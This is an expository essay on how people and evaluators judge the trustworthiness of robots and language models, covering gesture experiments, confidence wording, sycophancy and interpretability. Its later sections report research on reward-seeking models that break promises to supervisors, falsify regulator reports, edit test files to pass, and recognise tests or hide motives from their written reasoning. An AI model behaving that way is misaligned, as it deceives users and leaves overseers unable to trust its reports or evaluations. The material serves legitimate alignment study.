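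Shared errors can make judgements look more accurate than they are. Suppose the colleagues and the robot both mistake cheerfulness for benevolence, so that each set of judgements correlates at 0.7 with cheerfulness and not at all with benevolence. The two sets will still correlate with each other at about 0.49, which a researcher could misread as moderate accuracy in judging benevolence.

The judgement can be hard to measure as well. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation for mixing questions about whether the system has integrity, whether the respondent can trust it, and whether the respondent is familiar with it. A person can be familiar with a system and think it dishonest, so the total score does not measure perceived trustworthiness alone. A middle rating is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the system meets half of the person's requirements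 or that the person does not know whether it meets them. A questionnaire could let people mark each requirement as met, not met or uncertain, as Schlicker and colleagues do in their model.

Researchers can establish a criterion more easily for particular acts than for character. Laubrock could score judgements of hotel reviews because the data recorded which reviews were genuine. Similarly, a fire service could record which promises its firefighters kept and use those records to test the robot's predictions. This would measure how accurately the robot predicts whether firefighters will keep promises of that kind, but not whether they keep them out of honesty.

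## What experiments show about people reading robots and language models

People often can't say which cues they relied on, but an experimenter can find out by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same. Suppose two groups of firefighters hear the same report about a floor, one from a robot that nods while speaking and the other from a robot that stands still. If the first group believes the report more readily, the nodding has influenced them. The difference between the groups measures cue utilisation. To measure cue relevance, the experimenter also has to find out whether robots that nod give better reports, and many experiments leave this out.

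### Gestures between strangers

*Computationally modeling interpersonal trust* (Lee, Knox and colleagues, 2013) summarises and extends two experiments on gestures that the psychologist David DeSteno led in 2012. In the first, 43 pairs of students who were strangers got to know each other. Some pairs talked face to face for five minutes, and others exchanged typed messages. Each pair then played a game that nobody had mentioned beforehand. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. If both players gave away all their tokens, each earned $8. If one kept all four and the other gave all four away, the first earned $12 and the second earned nothing. Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give them.

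The face-to-face pairs were no more generous than the others, but their guesses were about 37 percent closer to the truth. The difference in accuracy only just reached statistical significance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of gestures, because partners who met in person heard each other's tone of voice too.

Coders then counted 12 kinds of gesture in the videos of the face-to-face pairs. No single gesture predicted how much a player gave, but the average of four did: touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning back. Players who made each of these gestures once more gave 0.15 fewer tokens, so a gift one token smaller corresponds to about 27 extra gestures in five minutes. More than three quarters of these four gestures were touches of the face or hands, so the measure mostly recorded fidgeting. Players also gave less to partners who made these gestures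 more often, which suggests that they responded to the gestures.

The finding is weakened by how the researchers chose the set of four gestures, which was partly by looking at which gestures went with selfish play in the same videos. There are 495 ways to pick four gestures out of 12, and even if no gesture were related to selfish play, we would expect about 25 of those sets to pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The researchers did not try every set, and they drew on earlier research about which gestures show unease. But they accepted that the finding was exploratory and needed a second experiment.

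### A robot as the actor

For that experiment, DeSteno's team used Nexi, a humanoid robot with a movable face, arms and upper body, because it could cross its arms in the same way for every participant without changing its voice or gaze. A human actor who crossed her arms on cue might also frown or speak more coldly without noticing, and nobody could tell which change the participants had reacted to.

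Sixty-four people each talked with Nexi for ten minutes and then played the token game with it. For 31 of them, Nexi made each of the four gestures between one and three times. For the other 33, it made different gestures but moved about as much overall. Two hidden operators controlled the robot. The one who supplied its voice and head movements didn't know which gestures each participant saw, so she couldn't unconsciously sound less friendly with one group.

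Participants who saw the four gestures rated Nexi as less trustworthy, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, though they liked it just as much. Those who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and offered it fewer. The experiment gives good evidence that the gestures lowered trust, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw them. The evidence that trust affected the tokens is weaker, because the researchers could not assign people their level of trust. Apart from the link through trust, the gestures had no significant effect on the tokens.

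These results are not evidence about Nexi's own trustworthiness. The robot had no use for money and no plan to keep its tokens, and the experimenters chose its gestures at random, so its crossed arms had no bearing on how it would play. Participants took a cue that might work for people and applied it to a machine. A rescue robot that crossed its arms while reporting on a floor might likewise lose the firefighter's trust, even though the floor was no weaker. A manufacturer could also remove the gestures from a robot that gives bad reports without improving the reports.

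### Whether the gestures predict anything

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a computer could predict a player's gift from the four gestures. They used videos of 112 people, including 20 pairs from DeSteno's first experiment. A learning program received the number and duration of each gesture for both partners. The researchers trained it on 111 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person. The table shows how far each method's predictions were from the number of tokens the person gave.

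| Method | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.46 |
| The partner's own guess | 1.00 |
| Always guessing two tokens | 0.83 |
| Program using the gestures | 0.74 |
| Program also using the order of the gestures | 0.71 |

The program beat the human players, but so did guessing two tokens every time without observing anyone. The best program beat the players by 0.29 tokens, and the constant guess beat them by 0.17. Players gave 2.58 tokens on average but expected only 2.28, so part of their error came from pessimism about other people.

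Only the last version of the program was significantly better than the constant guess, and its score is probably too favourable because each person whose gift it predicted had already influenced its design. Lee and colleagues chose which sequences of gestures to count by comparing generous and less generous players from the same group of 112. They also left out some other features after seeing that these made the predictions worse.

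The gestures may also mean different things in different settings. Lee and colleagues told another 32 students that players gave one token on average. In this group, the combination of smiling, leaning forward, open arms and arms in the lap went with larger gifts. But adding these gestures to the program for the original players raised its error from 0.74 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that signs of reluctance are informative where most people are generous, and that signs of warmth are informative where people expect selfishness.

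An independent team found no link between the gestures and selfishness. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes. Each student then decided, for each partner, whether to keep $3 or transfer it, which doubled its value. The researchers used DeSteno's coding instructions to count the same four gestures in 90 of the students. Those who kept the money from both partners averaged 5.1 of each gesture and those who transferred it to both averaged 4.7, a difference well within what chance would produce. The gestures also didn't predict whom the students expected to be selfish.

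The students' guesses about how others would treat them were right in 109 of 206 cases, when chance would have given 108. Because 66 percent of the decisions were to transfer the money, always guessing "transfer" would have been more accurate than the students' 53 percent. In 87 percent of cases, students expected the same treatment they had just given. They may have used their own decision as a guide to the other person's, or adjusted their expectations afterwards to justify it. People who watched the videos without knowing about the game were right slightly more often than chance, but the result fell just short of significance. Two people who watched the same conversation agreed no more often than chance would predict, so they probably did not rely on a shared set of cues.

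Manson and colleagues' result shows that the gestures are not dependable evidence of selfishness in every meeting between strangers. It doesn't prove that DeSteno's result was a fluke, because Manson and colleagues used larger groups and an all-or-nothing choice. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, however, reports that people can predict whether strangers will cooperate from sparse information about the person and the situation. Faces seem to contribute little to this, judging by *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*. People may therefore have some skill at reading strangers that doesn't come from noticing crossed arms or a firm chin.

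### Human-like form and movement

A robot's gestures affect how people treat it. *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust* compared a robot that used nonverbal communication with one that used very little. The 29 players whose choices reflected trust gave the more communicative robot significantly more "energy cells" in the first scene, after they had got to know the robots but before either had disappointed them. Gestures may matter most at this point because players have little other evidence to judge the robots by.

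A human-like form can also change how people respond to other cues. In *Do we trust social robots*, players of a trust game received a promise from their partner. A robot's promise increased trust only among players who saw the robot as very similar to a human. The researchers found a similar pattern when the partner was a real person, but not when it was a computer in a box. However, players formed their own impressions of the robot, so those who saw it as human-like may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

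In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) tested a cue whose relevance they had fixed in advance. Participants watched a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-fingered gripper point in a direction, and all three were equally reliable. An eye tracker recorded whether participants looked ahead to where each one pointed. They did so for the human and humanoid hands but not for the gripper, so they neglected good information because of the shape of its source. How much they trusted each hand was not directly related to whether they used its pointing, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. If the rescue robot has a gripper, its makers might do better to have it shine a light on the relevant beam instead of pointing.

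Bailey (2025), in *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, varied AI teammates' human-likeness and reliability in a series of experiments. In one, participants saw pictures from Google Maps together with answers from an AI teammate and a human one. A more human-like AI could gain more trust, but this depended on how reliable it was, and Bailey warns of overtrust when a human-like AI is unreliable. An AI teammate that used emojis could create a sense of social connection and gain trust, but this effect also varied with reliability.

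An experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper seems to point the other way. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed motionless with others. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, people engaged more deeply with the expressive version. But its mistakes made them more suspicious than the motionless version's did. The participants were all young Western men, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, and the mistakes were in conversation rather than physical work.

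One possible explanation is that the two kinds of mistake differ in how easy they are to notice. Anyone can tell when a robot interrupts, but a wrong answer about an unfamiliar picture may seem as plausible as a right one. If so, human-like features raise trust while mistakes go unnoticed, then deepen the disappointment once people notice the mistakes. This would be bad for the firefighter, who can't tell a friendly robot's false report about a floor from a true one until she steps onto the floor.

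A person's movement can also give a robot information. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, analysed how people moved during the Bristol search for imaginary gas leaks, in which some participants' robots stopped answering calls for a time. Beacons on the participants' hard hats and the two robots recorded their positions. The researchers measured how closely the patterns in a participant's and a robot's speeds matched whenever the two were within two metres of each other. Among the ten people analysed whose robots had stopped answering, those who afterwards moved less in step with the blue robot lost more trust (a correlation of −0.65). The correlation for the red robot, −0.42, was not significant.

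A robot could use such a measure to detect a drop in a teammate's trust without asking her. But the evidence is weak. Webb and colleagues tested four correlations, two in each group, and only this one was significant. Four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19 percent of the time. Experimenters steered the robots by remote control, so a change in coordination could have come from them as well as the participants. Even if the correlation is real, people may have fallen out of step because they had lost trust, or lost trust because working together had become awkward.

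### What the label "AI" changes

People may judge a teammate differently just because they know it is a machine. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, tested this with 127 people, most of them students. Participants imagined that a new data analyst called Dawn had joined their five-person team, which was organising an author's book tour. They all read the same profile of Dawn's qualities, awards and feedback from colleagues, except that 59 read that Dawn was an AI and 68 that Dawn was a person.

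| Measure (scale of 1 to 5) | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the new teammate | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Trust based on competence and reliability | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Trust based on emotional ties | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The label significantly lowered ratings of trustworthiness and emotional trust, but not of trust in competence. This makes sense because the profile gave plenty of evidence of Dawn's skill but little about whether Dawn would care about anyone, so participants had to judge that from their beliefs about AI and people.

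Georganta and Ulfert also found no difference in trusting behaviour, but their measure was weak. Participants chose how the team should divide its tasks and respond to a change of plan. Leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together as high trust. These choices concerned the whole team, not just Dawn. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so it had little room to fall if the label did reduce trust.

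Dawn didn't exist, so neither group's ratings can be right or wrong. The lower ratings for the AI don't necessarily show prejudice. An AI with the same record as a person may have the same skill, but people disagree about whether it can have the same concern for its colleagues. To find out whether people give the label too much weight, researchers would have to compare people's ratings of real human and AI teammates with how those teammates later behave.

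### How people read a language model's wording

A language model can be a useful test case because researchers can measure its confidence and compare it with how confident it sounds. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. This *internal confidence* is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users could infer the model's internal confidence from that text.

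The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States and showed each one 40 questions with a model's answers. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics and history, and the rest were short trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

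Steyvers and colleagues used two measures of how good these estimates were. *Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and accuracy. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence, took the gap in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If the firefighter is 90 percent sure of each of ten reports and six of them are right, her calibration error is 0.3. If she were 60 percent sure of each, it would be zero, but she still wouldn't know which four to reject.

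*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares the models' internal confidence with the estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Internal confidence | Participants |
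|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations reflected little of this difference. Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

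In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence the model expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation that followed (long, short or none). Across participants, every question appeared in all nine versions, so participants could not tell from the expressed confidence or the length whether the answer was right.

Participants believed an answer less when the model expressed doubt, and more when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them recognise correct answers. The discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had better reason to respond to expressions of doubt than to length, because "I am not sure" has an ordinary meaning and they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had assigned it regardless of the facts.

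*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* found that people resisted wrong answers best when the answers were of medium length, which suggests that the shortest text isn't always the safest. An explanation can contain the clue that exposes a mistake, but the reader has to examine its content to find it. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that many participants simply took length as a sign of quality.

There are two possible reasons why models write explanations that are too convincing. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also commit to an answer and then produce whatever text fits it best, much as people exaggerate the merits of a choice they have already made. The experiments did not test either possibility.

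### Matching the words to the confidence

Hedging would be a useful cue if a model hedged only when its internal confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalysing only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They kept the "not sure" versions for low-confidence answers and the "sure" versions for high-confidence answers. Participants' calibration and discrimination were better with these explanations than with ordinary ones for all three models.

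No participant used a model that always hedged appropriately. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously, in which case the simulation understates the benefit. They might also stop noticing a phrase they read many times a day. Finding out would require a long trial with one consistent model.

Better judgements did not improve participants' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model in 39 percent. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if there is a better alternative, and most participants knew too little about the subjects to have one. The firefighter does have alternatives if the robot reports low confidence about a floor, because she can test the floor with a pole or take another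 route.

These models are old, and current ones would get far more of the questions right. That would improve users' calibration even if they read cues no better. Someone who is 85 percent sure of every answer has a calibration error of 0.30 with a model that is right 55 percent of the time, but only 0.05 with one that is right 90 percent of the time. She is no better at spotting wrong answers, and she gets less practice because they are rarer.

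Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence is also only as useful as that confidence is accurate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that mistakes as different as miscounting the letters in a word and using a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) on a simple sum have a common cause, a mismatch between the model's confidence and reality. It treats this mismatch as a particular concern for models that act as agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to go ahead, check their work or ask for help. The standard measure of calibration error comes from classification tasks with a fixed set of answers and doesn't capture these repeated decisions.

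### When the model agrees with the user

Agreement is another cue people can take from a model's answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model always answered first, so there was no user opinion for it to agree with. In ordinary use, people often state their own view and ask whether it is right. A model that tends to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophantic*, and its agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

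An invented example shows how poor. Suppose the firefighter judges correctly whether a floor is safe 60 percent of the time, and she asks a robot that is right 80 percent of the time whatever she thinks. If it agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86.

A sycophantic robot might agree with her 95 percent of the time when she is right and 90 percent when she is wrong. Its agreement raises the probability that she is right only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.36), or about 0.61. Both robots use the same words, so she can't tell from a single "yes" how strongly it supports her opinion. She can protect herself by asking about the floor before giving that opinion.

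An experimenter could measure how far agreement misleads people by having half the participants tell the model their opinion before it answers and the other half tell it afterwards. If the first group trusted the model more even though its answers to them were less accurate, they would be giving agreement too much weight.

Bailey studied a related quality called *social alignment*, an AI's ability to adapt its behaviour to people's social expectations. Adapting well could increase trust, but adapting badly had a larger effect, leading to mistrust and worse performance. This gives developers a reason to make their systems agreeable. But an AI can adapt its manner without adapting its conclusions, and an experiment that changed both at once could not show which had increased trust.

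### Which cues people overuse and neglect

Length is the clearest example of an overused cue, because Steyvers and colleagues measured both its effect on people's confidence and its failure to help them. The four gestures were irrelevant when Nexi made them, and their relevance between people is doubtful. A human-like appearance is harder to classify because it doesn't indicate whether a machine's answers are correct, but it may help people understand what the machine is pointing at or about to do. It becomes a problem when people treat ease of communication as evidence of reliability.

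Some of the cues people neglect are very ordinary. The students who guessed how others would treat them could have done better by ignoring their partners and relying on how people usually behave. The participants who ignored the gripper's pointing missed reliable information that was in plain view. A model's internal confidence doesn't count as a neglected cue, because users can't see it.

When useful information is hidden, the developer has to display it, for example by matching the model's hedging to its internal confidence. The developer can also remove misleading cues, for example by keeping explanations the same length regardless of the model's confidence. Jones and colleagues found that telling people the correct answers afterwards also helps.

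For the rescue robot, a fire service could combine the first and last of these by recording whether each floor held and using the results to set the robot's wording. If floors the robot calls "safe" hold 99 times in 100 and those it calls "probably safe" hold 80 times in 100, the firefighter can learn what each phrase means, regardless of how the robot looks or moves its arms.

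## Telling apart hidden motives that produce the same behaviour

The firefighter can use a record of which floors held to learn how often the robot is right, but not what the robot is trying to achieve with its reports, which matters once conditions change.

Suppose one AI assistant wants to help its users and another wants them to give it good ratings. ("Wants" means only that the assistant's behaviour follows that aim, whether or not it feels anything.) When a user asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula, both assistants fix it, because a working formula helps the user and earns a good rating. If all their work is like this, their records will look the same even after a thousand requests. An observer who began by giving the two motives equal odds should still do so, because evidence that is equally likely under both motives can't favour either.

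A helpful assistant and a rating-seeking one tend to behave differently when a user proudly shows them a business plan with a fatal flaw and would rate praise more highly than criticism. Suppose the helpful assistant points out the flaw 90 percent of the time and the rating-seeker 20 percent. Seeing an assistant point out the flaw once then raises the probability that it is the helpful kind from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. But this inference works only if the rating-seeker expects praise to get a higher rating. If it believes that this user prefers frankness, it will be frank too, so the observer has to know what the assistant believes about ratings as well as what it does.

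Unlike a mimic, a rating-seeker may not be pretending, because training can produce the wrong aim by accident. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead, which looked like perfect play as long as the coin stayed there.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

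For a language model, the rating often comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its answers during training. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

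The obvious test for reward-seeking is to state in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another, but a reward-seeking model can pass it. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. Other models took such a conflict for a trap and sided with the user or developer because they expected the real grader to reward that.

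Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. One set described an OpenAI grader that gave higher scores to Python code with single quotation marks. The documents never showed an AI writing code to suit the grader, so a model trained on them had no example of that behaviour to copy.

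One new belief was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes single quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore taught each model two opposed preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants single quotes and users want double, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

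gap = R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single),

where R is the share of programs in which the copy uses single quotes. If the two shares were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, whatever its own taste in quotation marks, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

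For most comparisons, the researchers replaced R with its log odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a change of a few percentage points matters more near 0 or 100 percent. Going from 50 to 59 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies them by 11.

The experiment used three coding-style choices on which a model has no strong reason to take sides, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. It tested four versions of o3, which OpenAI had saved at successive points in one training run that included no safety training. Each version required 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during training in every pair that included the grader, and stayed flat or changed comparatively little in the other pairs.

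The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
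| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The honesty of the late version that broke 9 percent of its promises depended heavily on what it believed would score well, but an assessor who saw only that version might have called it honest.

### What the gap can and cannot separate

The gap might have grown because later versions remember the documents better. Suppose a model sides with the grader whenever it remembers the documents, and an early version remembers them in 20 percent of tasks and a late one in 60 percent. The gap would triple without any change of motive. The flat results for the other pairings don't exclude this explanation, because a model with no preference between users and EU law will show no gap between them however well it remembers the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined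 this explanation and several others, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. The promise test supports their conclusion. Both sets of documents cut the early version's promise-breaking well below its original rate, so it had clearly absorbed something from them, but its behaviour depended much less on which party wanted what than later versions' behaviour did.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap identified the right party every time. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the copy had at least moved towards users. That is plausible, but the check is weaker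 evidence for the measure when they attribute a miss to the test case instead.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide a better check because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing coding tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

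The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also needed many attempts to get the documents to influence behaviour reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

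Some motives can't be told apart even when the method works perfectly. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek approval only to avoid being modified by its developers. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself. A researcher trying to distinguish the two models would need a further situation, such as one in which pleasing the grader leads to modification.

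### Models that recognise a test

A situation that separates two motives is often unusual, and a model may notice that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports later results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. However, Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of tests, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

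Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves, and there is evidence that it can. When researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the rate at which it acted covertly changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the assessor will observe misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent of cases. In ordinary use, where the model hardly ever suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10 percent. Running more of the same tests would make the assessor more confident in the 2.8 percent figure without bringing it closer to the rate in ordinary use.

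The supermarket volunteers may also have behaved better because a researcher was on the call. Observers can sometimes watch people without telling them. A model may have only the text it is given as evidence of whether it is being tested, so a developer who wants a realistic test has to make that text resemble ordinary use.

The contrastive method avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but it doesn't hide that a task is a test. Ten of the 14 coding tests involved dilemmas such as whether to disable a monitoring system. Højmark and colleagues included them partly because they expected ambiguous scenarios to make models reason more about grading. The average gap may therefore be larger than it would be in routine programming. Consistent with this, the rise during training was weaker and less certain on ordinary programming exercises, although it was strong on the short Python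 problems.

### Reading traits from internal activity

Researchers can look inside a language model, whereas Bacharach and Gambetta assumed that observers can't look inside a trustee. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers with access to the model can see all of these numbers, change any of them and run the model again from exactly the same starting state (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*), which nobody can do with a human trustee such as a firefighter.

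Seeing the numbers isn't the same as knowing what they mean. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* to connect activations with traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in an evil way and then in a harmless way. Another model checks that the answers show what the researchers asked for. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

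v = average(evil answers) − average(harmless answers).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new answer whose first number is close to 3 looks evil by this measure. To check the vector, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes and see whether the answers become more evil.

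Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that such vectors formed in one model, OLMo-3, within the first 0.22 percent of its initial training on text, and that these early vectors still worked on the finished assistant. A model can represent evil long before developers train it to be an assistant, and it keeps that representation afterwards. Finding the vector in a model is not evidence of bad character, just as a kind novelist can write a convincing villain. How strongly the model's activity lies along the vector in ordinary work could be informative.

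Trustworthiness is hard to judge this way. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two models and found that both expressed trustworthiness by default when they answered as clinicians. The models' defaults matched a psychologist's opinion of which clinician traits are desirable on 16 of 17 traits. However, a language model scored the defaults from the written answers, so the result shows that the models sounded like good clinicians. It doesn't show whether they would protect a patient's interests if that meant giving something else up. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding more of a trait's vector generally changed the model's answers to a personality questionnaire proportionally. "Dependable" was the exception, possibly because the model already scored high on conscientiousness.

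Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model's activity had moved from its usual assistant character. They had a model play one of 275 roles in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Its distance from the assistant character in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then gave harmful answers, which accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon, so the distance showed that the model had left its usual character but not which character it had adopted.

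Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that produces readings in words. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction. The readings suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions, where it never mentioned the suspicion. The figure was below 1 percent in real conversations. This difference matters because a method that found suspicion everywhere could not show when the model actually suspected a test.

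Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had trained to have one hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated or human auditor has to find the motive behind these habits. With the readings, but without the data used to implant the motive, the auditor succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools.

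### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. This *chain of thought* is much easier to read than activations, and it is sometimes very revealing. In one transcript, the late version of o3 noted that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and planned to make the commitment and then break it.

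A model's silence about the grader is much weaker evidence of its motive than a mention. In the researchers' tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 of every 100 transcripts, therefore, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. Suppose a model mentions the grader in 30 percent of the cases in which it is trying to please the grader, and in 2 percent of other cases. A mention then multiplies the odds that it is trying to please the grader by 15, whereas silence multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.7. Claude's unprompted mentions of tests also fell as it became better at recognising them, which is another reason not to treat silence as reassurance.

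Written reasoning can also give the wrong explanation. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. The models' answers changed, but their stated reasons didn't mention the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length give their real reasons more often, but not always. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that the reliability of the reasoning depends on the model, the task and how the reasoning is structured, so a good result on arithmetic problems doesn't show that an explanation of why a robot chose a route is reliable.

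A researcher can test an explanation by changing the factor presented as decisive, as *Position* (2026) describes. If the rescue robot writes that it sent the firefighter left because of smoke on the right, the researcher can remove the smoke and run the robot again. If it still sends her left, the smoke wasn't the reason, or wasn't the only one. Researchers can also insert a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

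### Access to the property or one more cue

The best argument that internal readings give access to hidden properties is that researchers can change what they measure and see whether the behaviour changes. Someone who judges a man's honesty by his steady gaze can't alter his honesty to see whether his gaze changes. Lu and colleagues stopped a model's activity from drifting too far from the assistant character, which cut harmful answers to manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent without making the model less capable. The quantity they measured was therefore part of what produced the behaviour, or at least closely tied to it.

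Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for an internal representation to count as something like a belief. It must be *accurate*, *coherent* (so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true) and *uniform* across topics, and the model must *use* it to decide what to output. A reading that met all four would be tied much more closely to the hidden property than a firm chin is to honesty. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they leave open whether any model meets all four.

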